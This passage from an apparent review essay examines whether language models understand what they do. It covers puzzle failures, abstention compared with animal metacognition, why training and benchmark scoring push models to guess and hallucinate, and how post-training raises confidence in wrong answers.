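Lawsen also argued that models failed the larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles because they ran out of tokens. At about ten tokens per move, the solution for 13 disks takes some 82,000 tokens, more than the limit of 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues have removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. The limit does not explain the failures at eight disks, where the solution needs only about 2,550 tokens and the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues let Gemini give its solution a few moves at a time, it still began to fail at about eight disks.

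A sudden collapse doesn't prove that a model lacks a general method, though. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, test the idea that a system with a real method should get worse gradually, while one that relies on familiar patterns should collapse. Yet they also give a formula that undermines this contrast. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, its chance of completing the puzzle is roughly

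*P*(success) ≈ *p*^(2*ⁿ* − 1).

Suppose a model has learned the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi but gets one move in a hundred wrong. It will solve the five-disk puzzle 73% of the time, the eight-disk puzzle 8% of the time and the ten-disk puzzle about once in 29,000 attempts. A careful person who had to write out the 1,023 moves of the ten-disk solution without a board might do no better.

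Occasional slips don't account for everything in Apple's results. If Claude slipped at a constant rate, its first mistake would on average come at the same move regardless of the number of disks. Instead, it came after more than 100 moves with ten disks but before move 50 with twelve. Occasional slips also don't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder. Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, thinks the models were sensibly looking for an alternative to thousands of error-prone moves. As The Decoder reports, he points out that they can instantly write a program that solves the puzzle for 15 disks, which he takes as a sign of functional understanding.

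Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are well known and probably appear in the training data. They compare a model that relies on outside tools to the man in the Chinese Room. Reproducing a textbook program does prove little, but listing the moves is not a much better test of understanding, because it mostly measures whether a model can repeat a procedure hundreds of times without an error. Changing a rule would reveal more, for instance by forbidding any move directly between the first and last pegs. The textbook program would then produce illegal moves, but a model that understood why the program worked could adapt it.

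### How quickly the failures disappear

Failures on some tests have almost disappeared in newer models, so critics who base their case on failures have to keep finding new ones. The potemkin experiment used models from 2024 and early 2025, and its error rates may not hold for current ones. But Utsho and colleagues still found sharp drops in accuracy on nine kinds of puzzle, with models that included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

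The ARC-AGI-2 test consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People can do this without special knowledge, and the test's makers wanted puzzles that could not be solved from memory. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025, and the company's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026.

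Perhaps models in 2026 can grasp an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, and models in 2025 could not. Anyone who took the score of 3.0% as proof that something was missing has a reason to accept this. The other possibility is that the test never measured understanding. Developers may have trained later models on many similar puzzles, or the models may try a huge number of candidate rules until one fits. Millière and Buckner describe a sceptical view that models do well on tasks that resemble their training data and fail on others. On that view, a rising score may only mean that more of the test now resembles the training data.

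A sceptic can, without contradiction, treat a low score as evidence against understanding but not treat a high score as evidence for it. Someone who can't boil an egg is not a chef, but many people who aren't chefs can boil one. The sceptic must, however, give up ARC-AGI-2 as evidence against GPT-5.6 Sol. Similarly, anyone who dismissed the 3.0% score as a quirk of the format can hardly present the 92.5% score as proof of understanding.

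New test items can help decide between the two readings. Shojaee and colleagues give an example from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. People did better on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, which suggests that the 2025 problems were easier. Models did worse on them, possibly because they had seen the 2024 problems in training. For ARC-AGI-2, researchers could write new puzzles that people find just as hard as the old ones but that use different kinds of rule. If GPT-5.6 Sol still scored around 90%, familiarity with the old puzzles would not explain its success. If its score dropped sharply while people's scores stayed the same, the 92.5% would be weak evidence of its ability to grasp a new rule.

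### A result that would separate the two sides

The dispute over potemkin understanding also needs a comparison with people. Researchers could select people and current models that define a concept correctly, give both the same new tasks of judging, writing and editing examples, and let both check their work. If the people made about as many mistakes as the models, failing the define-then-apply test would be no reason to deny models an understanding that we grant to people.

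Exams work for people because their mistakes follow a pattern, so the error rate alone would not be enough. Suppose a person and a model each write ten haikus and get four wrong. If all four of the person's mistakes are middle lines with eight syllables, a teacher can identify the misunderstanding and predict the next mistake. If the model's four mistakes have nothing in common, and it gives the correct syllable count whenever someone asks, its right answers are a poor guide to what it will do next. That would support Mancoridis and colleagues even though the two scores are the same. Their objection to using human exams for a particular model would fail if its answers to half of the questions predicted its answers to the other half as well as a person's do, including when the second half required a different use of the concept.

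Researchers could also check whether a model uses the same internal representation to define a concept and to apply it. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude relied on separate representations to name a language and to write in it. If a model's explanation of rhyme and its choice of rhyming words also depended on separate representations, a good explanation would be weak evidence that the model could write a rhyming poem. If changing one representation altered both the explanation and the poem in matching ways, researchers would have much better reason to trust the explanation.

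## Whether knowing when to abstain requires understanding

Teachers often treat a well-judged "I don't know" as a sign of understanding. A pupil who skips only the questions they would have got wrong seems to know the subject well enough to see which parts they haven't mastered. Researchers could reliably learn about a language model's understanding from the questions it declines, as well as from its answers, only if a system that doesn't understand a subject also can't tell when to abstain.

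A system abstains well if it declines mostly questions that it would get wrong and answers mostly questions that it would get right. Understanding and good abstention can combine in four ways, and there is an everyday case of each:

| | Abstains well | Abstains badly |
|---|---|---|
| Understands the subject | A student who skips the exam questions she is unsure of | A person who uses zippers daily and wrongly believes he could explain how they work |
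| Does not understand it | A machine that reads digits and rejects blurred images | The same machine without a rejection rule, which names a digit for every smudge |

The digit reader is meant to show that a system can abstain well without understanding, and the zipper is meant to show that someone can understand a subject without seeing where that understanding stops. One clear case of each would be enough to show that good abstention is neither sufficient nor necessary for understanding, but both examples are open to dispute.

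### A digit reader with a fixed rule

Suppose a post office uses a small neural network to read handwritten postcodes. For each image, the network computes a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. Its makers add a rule that accepts the most probable digit if its probability is above 0.9 and otherwise sends the envelope to a clerk. This is Chow's rule when a rejection counts as one-tenth as bad as an error. A clear 7 might get a probability of 0.98, so the machine accepts it. A smudge might get 0.55 for 4 and 0.41 for 9, so the clerk reads it. If the probabilities are well calibrated, fewer than one in ten of the accepted digits will be wrong.

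This machine abstains better than a tired clerk who guesses at every smudge, yet it doesn't understand that 7 is more than 4 or that a postcode helps a letter reach a house. The two imaginary programs from Chen and colleagues also show that knowing when to abstain can be separate from understanding. EQUATION has the better claim to understand falling objects, but only LOOK-UP ever fails to give a prediction. Language models may offer a real example, since a very small model has the lowest hallucination rate on one benchmark.

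Someone who thinks abstention requires understanding can reply that the digit reader abstains well only on the kind of image it was built to read. If someone writes a capital S, the network may give 5 a probability of 0.97, because it has to divide its probability among ten digits and 5 looks most like an S. To reject the S, it would need some information about letters. Similarly, for a system to decline to name the year of Marie Curie's third Nobel Prize because there was no third prize, it needs to know how many she won.

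This reply is right that abstaining well across many kinds of question takes a good deal of knowledge. But it also implies that abstaining well on one kind is poor evidence of understanding, since a fixed rule can achieve it.

### Animals that decline a test

Psychologists have a similar problem with animals, which can't explain why they decline a test. In 1995, J. D. Smith and colleagues trained a dolphin to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone, down to 1,200 hertz. A third paddle let it swap the trial for an easy one. The dolphin rarely pressed the third paddle after low tones, but pressed it more often as the tones approached 2,100 hertz, where it made the most mistakes.

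The dolphin could have learned that certain tones often brought no reward and treated them as a signal to press the third paddle, without noticing any uncertainty of its own, as Hampton explains in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009). Hampton calls such signals public, because an observer could use them equally well. A friend, for example, can estimate about as well as you can whether you could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology. But only you can search your memory for the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, so your judgment of whether you remember it relies on private information.

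Hampton had already designed an experiment to separate the two. In each trial of *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember* (Hampton, 2001), a monkey saw a picture and then waited. On two-thirds of the trials, it then chose whether to take a memory test or decline it, and on the other third it had to take the test. The test was to pick the original picture from a set. A correct choice earned a favourite food, a wrong one earned nothing, and declining always earned a less attractive food.

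The forced tests show whether a monkey declines the right trials. Suppose it remembers the picture on 60% of trials and otherwise guesses among four pictures. On forced tests, it will be right 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 70% of the time. On the tests it chooses to take, it will also be right 70% of the time if it declines at random, but 100% of the time if it declines whenever it has forgotten.

Of the two monkeys in Hampton's study, one met all of Hampton's criteria for knowing when it remembered, and the other met all but one. Crystal (2019) reproduces the results of a monkey that declined more tests after long delays and was more accurate on chosen tests than on forced ones, particularly when the tests were difficult. The monkey could have learned to decline after any long wait without checking its memory, which would explain the first finding. But that rule would not make it more accurate on chosen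 tests than on forced ones with the same long delay.

The monkeys also had to choose whether to take the test before they saw it. This rules out two explanations that don't involve monitoring memory. An animal that doesn't know the answer may look back and forth between the options, and could learn to decline whenever it notices itself doing so. Or, if the option to decline is on the screen with the test, the animal may press it because no other response is strong enough to come first.

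Two monkeys are a small sample, and Hampton acknowledges that other cues are possible. A monkey might, for example, learn to decline after a noise or an itch distracts it from the picture on the screen. Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, tested six monkeys to see whether they relied on such learned cues. After training on one memory task, the monkeys faced three new conditions. They declined more often in the two that weakened memory and less often in the one that strengthened it, which would be surprising if they had only learned which cues went with failure in the original task. In *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys*, a 2025 study, six monkeys judged their memory accurately both while they waited and at the time of the test.

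### Whether the monkeys think about their memory

The philosopher Peter Carruthers argued in 2008 that animals can behave in this way without any thoughts about their own minds. His explanation is that beliefs and desires vary in strength. Suppose the favourite food is worth 3 to a monkey and the certain food is worth 2. With a clear memory of the picture, the monkey might expect to succeed nine times in ten, so the test is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and the monkey takes it. With a faint memory, it might expect to succeed half the time, so the test is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and the monkey declines. On this account, the monkey needs a memory of the picture and expectations about food, but it doesn't need to think "I have forgotten".

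The generalization tests are evidence that monkeys respond to the state of their memory and not to a noise or a long wait. Carruthers can accept this, so the tests don't refute this explanation. A better reply is that the monkeys chose before the test appeared. They had no picture to recognize yet, so something in the monkey had to connect the strength of its memory with its chances on a later test. Defenders of animal metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking, can call that connection a simple form of monitoring. Hampton suggests that a monkey might detect only whether a memory is present, without retrieving what the memory is about.

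The two sides are then not far apart. Hampton allows that an animal could learn to respond to a private state just as it learns to respond to a light, and claims only that some of this behaviour "appears to be based on introspection" (Hampton, 2019). Carruthers wants evidence that the monkey represents the memory as a memory, rather than only responding to its strength. The experiments support the view that monkeys use information about their own memory, but they don't show that monkeys have thoughts about it.

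Neither side's account implies that the monkey understands the picture. The monkey could remember a photograph of a sailing ship, and know that it remembers, without knowing what ships are for. Private information doesn't distinguish monkeys from the digit reader either. Two digit readers trained on different handwriting samples may reject different images, so someone looking only at the images can't fully predict what each will reject.

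Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, apply a similar description to people, animals and language models. A system forms a degree of confidence in its answer, then compares that confidence with a threshold to decide whether to answer. A digit reader can do both. Because the description fits systems with very different amounts of understanding, it is useful for studying abstention but can't show how much a system understands.

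### The illusion of explanatory depth

People who understand something often fail to notice where their understanding stops. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named one form of this failure the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the illusion, describes their method. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 items work, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step caused the next. They also answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Then they rated their understanding again.

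Across several versions of the experiment, people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence doesn't fully explain the result. Researchers have also found the illusion in children and experts.

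The participants understood part of how zippers work, so this is still an example of understanding without knowing one's limits. Someone may know that a zipper joins two strips of cloth, how to close it and what to do when it sticks, but not how the slider forces the teeth together. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts work. The question "How does this work?" makes this confusion easy, because someone who asks it about a Bluetooth speaker usually wants to connect a phone, not learn about radio waves. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* mentions another possible cause, which is that people count what they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system as something they know.

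The participants rated themselves and did not choose whether to answer, so the experiment did not measure abstention directly. But a person who is sure they understand zippers has no reason to decline a question about them. The same experiment shows that people can discover their limits. Mills and Keil (2004) write in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* that adults recognize the illusion by providing explanations. Before that, they lack an accurate view of how far their understanding goes.

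### Whether understanding includes seeing its limits

Some philosophers connect understanding closely with self-knowledge. Linda Zagzebski argued in 2001 that a person can know something without knowing that they know it, but cannot understand something without understanding that they understand it.

Even so, Zagzebski's claim concerns only what a person does understand. To know the limits of their understanding, a person must also be able to tell when they *don't* understand, and the zipper experiment shows that people often can't. Someone could be rightly aware that they understand how to close a zipper and wrongly believe that they understand how its teeth work. The experiment also makes Zagzebski's own claim harder to defend. If the feeling of understanding is much the same whether or not a person understands, it can hardly be what makes them aware that they do. Ylikoski, in *The Illusion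 of Depth of Understanding* (2009), argues that people's sense of understanding often doesn't match what they understand, and that scientists may have this illusion too.

A better argument for including limits starts from what understanding allows people to do. Chen and colleagues describe the philosopher James Woodward's view that seeing how things are connected means being able to answer questions about what would happen if something were different. The formula in EQUATION gives a fall of about 20 metres in two seconds. A student who understands it can say what would change on the Moon, and also that it would give the wrong answer for a feather in air. If she confidently applied it to the feather, we would conclude that she had misunderstood something about falling objects. Similarly, physicists learn a lot from imagining a surface without friction, but someone who didn't realize this was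 a simplification would misunderstand the physics.

So a person who understands a theory well must know something about where it stops working. Knowing the limits of one's own understanding is different, because it is knowledge about oneself rather than about falling objects. The student may know that the formula fails for feathers and still wrongly believe that she could calculate a feather's path. This mistake doesn't make her understanding of the formula any worse, but it will lead her to answer an exam question she should skip.

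A defender could say that fully understanding a subject would include knowing the gaps in one's understanding of it. That is hard to refute, because someone with full understanding would have no gaps to overlook. But people usually understand things only in part, and the illusion of explanatory depth concerns this partial understanding. Good abstention is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for understanding. The opposing view is still right that understanding a subject well includes knowing where its explanations stop applying, which can give a system a reason to abstain.

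Abstaining is better evidence of understanding when it varies correctly with the subject matter. If the student declines to use the formula for a feather in air but uses it for a feather in a vacuum, she shows that she knows why the formula fails in air. The digit reader's rejection of a smudge shows only that no digit had a probability above 0.9.

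## Why training inclines a model to answer

Language models often give dates that they have no basis for, even though they can output "I don't know" just as easily. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to both stages of training. They argue that pretraining makes some false statements unavoidable, and that the tests developers rely on afterwards reward guessing.

### From generating statements to judging them

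Kalai and colleagues begin their argument about pretraining with an easier task, which they call "Is-It-Valid". A program labels statements as valid or invalid. Half of the statements come from the same source as the training text, which they assume contains no errors. The other half are plausible errors picked at random. "There are 2 D's in LADDER" is valid, and "There is 1 G in CAT" is an error.

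Any language model can do this task, because it gives every statement a probability. Let *V* be the set of plausible valid responses and *E* the set of plausible errors, with |*V*| and |*E*| standing for their sizes. The rule is to label a response valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, and invalid otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

*err* ≥ 2 × *err*IIV − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

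The terms mean the following:

- *err* is the probability that a response the model generates is an error.
- *err*IIV is the share of test items that the classifier labels wrongly.
- |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A birthday question has two valid responses, the true date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so the ratio is about 0.005.
- *δ* measures one way in which the model departs from its source text. Take all the responses that the model gives a probability above 1/|*E*|. Add up their probabilities in the model, then in the source text. The difference between the two sums is *δ*.

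The factor of 2 comes from comparing the classifier's mistakes with the model's. If the classifier accepts an error, the model outputs that error with a probability above 1/|*E*|. The same error makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's. If the classifier rejects valid responses, the model must give each of them a probability of 1/|*E*| or less, so their total is at most |*V*|/|*E*|. But when *δ* is small, the total probability the model gives its low-probability responses is about the same as their total in the source text, and any of it that isn't on valid responses is on errors.

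Suppose someone asks for the birthday of a person the model never read about, and the source text would always answer with a date. A model with no information gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the classifier's threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. The true date makes up half of the test, so the classifier's error rate, *err*IIV, is ½. Since *δ* is 0, the model must be wrong at least 99.5% of the time, and its actual error rate is 364/365, or about 99.7%.

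A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, though its classifier also rejects the true date. The source text never answers this question with "I don't know" and the model always does, so *δ* is now 1 and the bound allows an error rate of zero.

### Facts that appear once

A model can learn to spell words it has rarely seen because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so knowing a thousand of them doesn't help a person work out another. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* gives another example, a sentence about who ate a tuna sandwich, where, when and why. If a model made up sentences of this kind, most would be false, however natural they sounded.

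To predict how often a model will get such facts wrong, we need to know how many of them its training text leaves out. Nobody can count missing facts directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate their share from the facts that appear only once. Kalai and colleagues call the estimate the singleton rate,

*sr* = |*S*| / *N*,

where *N* is the number of training examples and *S* is the set of questions whose answer appears in exactly one of them, ignoring abstentions.

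Suppose the text states a birthday 1,000 times, and 200 of these statements are the only mention of that person's birthday. The singleton rate is 20%. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't include that person's birthday. By the same reasoning, about 20% of further statements from the same source would concern someone whose birthday isn't in the text. A pretrained model that matches its source text can only guess those dates, so we should expect errors on at least about 20% of birthday questions. The errors need not involve the 200 people mentioned once, whose birthdays the model may have memorized. We use those people only to estimate how often a birthday will be missing from the text.

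The exact theorem subtracts some corrections. With a probability of at least 99%,

*err* ≥ *sr* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*,

where |*E*| is now the number of wrong answers to a single question (the smallest such number, if questions differ). The term with *N* allows for luck in which facts the text happens to include. With 100 million examples it is about 0.015, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees errors on about 18% of birthday questions if *δ* is zero. With only 10,000 examples it is about 0.9, and the theorem guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate no higher than about the singleton rate, so the bound is nearly as strong as it could be. They report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the predicted relationship.

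The singleton rate explains why models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, since nearly every capital appears many times, but it does not explain why models invent references to books and articles. A publication usually appears on its author's website, in indexes and in other people's references, so few appear only once. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors come from the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

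The clearest example of a poor model in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" is the trigram model of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only the words "out of", so it makes the same prediction whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If both prompts are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

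### Why the bound concerns pretrained models

The theorem about singletons assumes that the source text has no errors, that each fact has only one wording, and that people ask questions in the same proportions as the text answers them. Real training meets none of these conditions, and Kalai and colleagues expect this to add errors. The theorem also assumes that the answer to one question gives no clue to the answer to another. A model can do better than the theorem suggests if a fact is partly predictable, as a person's native language is from their country.

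The bound also depends on *δ* being small. Pretraining tends to make it small because it rewards a model for matching the probabilities in its text. If a model gave its high-probability responses too much probability overall, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, and training would usually make that change. *δ* is the rate at which the training loss changes as the scaling begins.

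Post-training has other goals, so *δ* can grow. It is large for the question-and-answer database joined to a calculator, which never hallucinates, and for the model that always outputs "I don't know". The bound therefore allows for chatbots that don't hallucinate. It does show that careful pretraining on true text is not enough to prevent hallucination, even if the text contains many abstentions.

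This kind of calibration differs from the kind users care about, which is whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model that learns to abstain when asked for birthdays it doesn't know moves away from its source text, which increases *δ*, but it doesn't become overconfident. Kalai and colleagues accept that a model which doesn't hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in their sense. Post-training does harm if it makes a model very confident in wrong answers.

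### The incentive to guess

Post-training could teach a model to abstain on facts that pretraining left out, but the most popular tests discourage this. They usually give one point for a correct answer and none for an error or an abstention, so the confidence threshold for answering is zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring. A model that guesses 1,000 unknown birthdays can expect to score 2.7 points more than one that abstains, because its 997 or so false answers lose no points.

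OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a quiz of 4,326 short factual questions, show how this affects a ranking. In their web summary, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's models:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy across all questions, although it made almost three times as many errors as gpt-5-thinking-mini. Of the questions each model answered, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 46% right and o4-mini 24%. If each error lost one point, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per hundred questions and o4-mini −51.

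o4-mini's small lead in right answers came from guessing. When Kalai and colleagues ran the quiz again for the 2026 article, they found a similar pattern, with GPT-5-mini getting 16.0% right and o4-mini 20.6%. When they told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell by about 62 percentage points, but its share of right answers rose by only about 6, so most of the answers it had been withholding would have been wrong.

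Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks used in influential rankings and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help solve the problem, and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

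These rankings affect models indirectly, because developers choose training data, methods and versions of a model partly by their scores. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in their web summary that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". To show how scoring can affect a developer's choice, they added a check that withheld an answer when two attempts disagreed. The check cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, but it raised the average score from 0.43 to 0.52 when each error carried a one-point penalty. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject this change, even though it made the model more reliable.

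The same scoring can also be used directly in training. In one common form of reinforcement learning, a program gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. A lucky guess then strengthens the habit of guessing, while abstaining never earns a reward.

### How post-training changes confidence

A model that guesses when unsure might still have low confidence in its guesses, so a separate confidence check could catch them. Catching them is harder if post-training also raises the model's confidence in wrong answers. OpenAI found that GPT-4's calibration got worse after reinforcement learning, and studies from 2026 examine how different post-training methods contribute to this problem.

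Post-training often begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample replies. Preference training then uses pairs of replies to the same prompt and makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the other. If raters prefer assured replies to hedged ones, the model learns to hedge less. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a further problem with direct preference optimization, a widely used form of preference training. Widening the gap between the two replies always improves the training score a little, even when the model has no knowledge to support the preferred one. Long training can therefore turn a slight preference for one date over another into near certainty.

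Huang and colleagues compared five pretrained models with 7 to 14 billion weights to their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. They calculated a model's confidence in an answer by averaging the probabilities of its tokens. The pretrained models each gave between 38 and 104 wrong answers with at least 95% confidence, and post-training multiplied these numbers by 10 to 35.

Qwen3-8B had the largest increase in wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence, from 50 to 1,768. This 35-fold increase exaggerates the damage, because post-training also made the model more confident of its right answers. Among all answers given with at least 95% confidence, 2.6% of the pretrained model's 1,935 were wrong, compared with 25.6% of the post-trained model's 6,908. That is still about a tenfold rise in the error rate, enough to make a 95% threshold nearly useless for deciding which answers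 to show a user.

The chat format, which uses markers to separate the user's words from the model's, contributes to the effect. Huang and colleagues removed these markers for three post-trained models and still found 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as in the pretrained versions. About half of the increase seen with the markers remained in Mistral-7B, a third in Qwen3-8B and a seventh in LLaMA-3-8B, so the counts do not support their conclusion that changes to the weights explain most of the increase. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation (2026)* cites a related finding that post-trained models are much more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it.

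Training methods affect a model's confidence differently. In one lineage of models, Huang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning concentrated probability on fewer answers, and preference training then pushed confidence in wrong answers towards certainty. *Know When You're Wrong (2026)* reports that supervised fine-tuning can instead repair calibration. In its experiment, Qwen3-4B, already trained with reinforcement learning, received further training by different methods on the same data. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3.4 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning and 13.5 after more reinforcement learning. Preference training produced a pattern similar to that of reinforcement learning.

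These results need not conflict. The training data in *Know When You're Wrong* covered the same tasks as the tests and included practice at judging answers. Imitating sample replies can teach a model how often its answers on a task are right, but it can also teach the model to sound certain about things it doesn't know.

Reinforcement learning can reverse the relationship between a model's confidence and its success, rather than simply destroying information about confidence. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained copies of one 7-billion-weight model on the same mathematics problems by different methods. They first measured confidence before the model began reasoning, using the probabilities for the first token of its reply. Their score was the chance that a problem the model solves has higher confidence than one it doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than a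 coin toss. The original model scored 0.594 on average. After reinforcement learning the score was 0.320, so the model tended to be more confident on the problems it would fail.

Confidence measured over the complete reasoning gave a different result. Li and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem, kept the most confident tenth and took a majority vote among them. For the model trained by reinforcement learning, this raised accuracy from 57.4% with all solutions to 62.8%. For the one trained by supervised fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 59.8% to 54.4%. A developer who measured the first model's confidence too early could conclude that it was no use for detecting errors. The early measurement uses only one token, so it may also partly reflect how a model tends to open its replies. It is unclear whether the pattern extends to factual questions such as birthdays, because reasoning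 can help solve an equation but cannot supply a date that the model never learned.

### Whether incentives explain why hallucination persists

The arithmetic of guessing is certain, but that doesn't show scoring is the main reason models still hallucinate. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) treat scoring as one of four sources, along with faulty or outdated training data, a trade-off between creativity and accuracy, and mathematical limits that they think make hallucination inevitable.

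The main proof numbers all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the true answer to each question as something other than the answer given by the model with the same number. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong. The paper also uses Turing's result that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

These proofs show that no model can answer every question correctly. Mohsin and colleagues can conclude that every model must hallucinate only by counting an abstention as a hallucination or ruling it out, and their proof about whether programs stop allows only the outputs 0 and 1. A model that replies "I don't know" hasn't answered the question, but it hasn't said anything false either. Kalai and colleagues make this point against claims in general that hallucination is inevitable. Faulty data is a better rival explanation,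 because a model that has learned a false statement from many websites may have learned nothing that contradicts it, and better scoring would not correct the mistake.

Another objection is that OpenAI released a model that abstains on half of SimpleQA while popular rankings still rewarded accuracy, so those rankings did not force the company to build a model that guesses. Kalai and colleagues can accept this, since they acknowledge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially and claim only that current scoring holds back further progress. Their claim is plausible, but their evidence for it is indirect. The benchmark count shows that the incentive exists and the consistency-check experiment shows its direction, but neither measures how much it affects developers' decisions.

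Kalai and colleagues told four leading models how their answers would be scored, including the penalty for errors. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but they still guessed too often when it was high. If models guessed only because errors went unpenalized, announcing a penalty should have stopped the bad guesses. The scoring explanation could still hold if habits from training under the old scoring persist when the instructions change, but overconfidence would produce the same result.

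Accuracy scoring rewards a model for answering but not for being confident. A correct guess earns the same point whether the model gives it a probability of 20% or 99%. The rise in confidence that Huang and colleagues measured therefore needs another explanation, such as preference training widening the gap between replies. When they limited this gap in one model, it made up to 35% fewer confident errors than with the standard method, which supports that explanation. Changing the scoring alone would not prevent the remaining errors. Even with a penalty of 9, which sets the answer threshold at 0.9, a model that is 95% confident of a wrong birthday would still maximize its expected score by giving it.

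## How a model registers that it does not know and decides whether to answer

A model that gives a wrong birthday with high confidence has no internal sign that it lacks the answer. Another model might give the same wrong date with only 20% confidence, despite an instruction to abstain below 50%. The second model has the sign but doesn't act on it. The user sees the same false date in both cases, so to tell these failures apart, researchers have to measure the model's confidence and test whether that confidence affects what the model does.

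### P(True) and P(IK)

In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020), Jiang, Araki and colleagues tested T5, BART and GPT-2, three strong models of the time, and found that the probabilities the models gave their answers did not match how often those answers were right. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues had more success with larger models, with up to 52 billion weights. They measured what a model knows about its own answers in two ways.

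P(True) applies to a particular answer. After the model answers a question, the researchers show it the question and its answer and ask whether the answer is true or false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "true".

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that a model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it answers. Researchers add a small output layer to the model and train it to predict this probability. They check a prediction by sampling many answers to the same question. If eight out of ten are right, the correct P(IK) is 0.8.

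Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) could separate right answers from wrong ones on tasks that included trivia, arithmetic and programming, and that larger models did better. The values were well calibrated when the prompt contained several solved examples, and less so without them. The models' judgments also improved if they first saw other answers they had given to the same question. If a model answers "Canberra" nine times and "Sydney" once, the other answers give it a reason to doubt "Sydney". It might miss the error if it saw "Sydney" alone, because models tend to find their own answers plausible.

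A model cannot tell which parts of its prompt it wrote, so P(True) is its judgment about Canberra rather than about itself. P(IK) comes closer to self-knowledge. After training only on trivia, the extra layer could partly separate the mathematics and programming questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, although its probabilities were poorly calibrated on these tasks. It also gave higher values when the prompt included a relevant document or a useful hint, even though its training had included no such prompts.

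A high P(IK) might mean only that a question is easy for everyone. Hampton, writing about animals, calls this kind of information public. To test this possibility, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of roughly equal ability that had learned from different text. Each model predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's, so P(IK) reflects some private information, though much of P(IK) may still reflect general difficulty.

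Later evidence supports P(True) only in part. Kumaran and colleagues showed four newer models their own answers to multiple-choice questions and asked them to rate their confidence in each on a ten-option scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the probabilities the models had given those answers when they first answered. The prompts for the ratings included no solved examples, unlike the prompts that produced the best results of 2022, and this may explain some of the difference.

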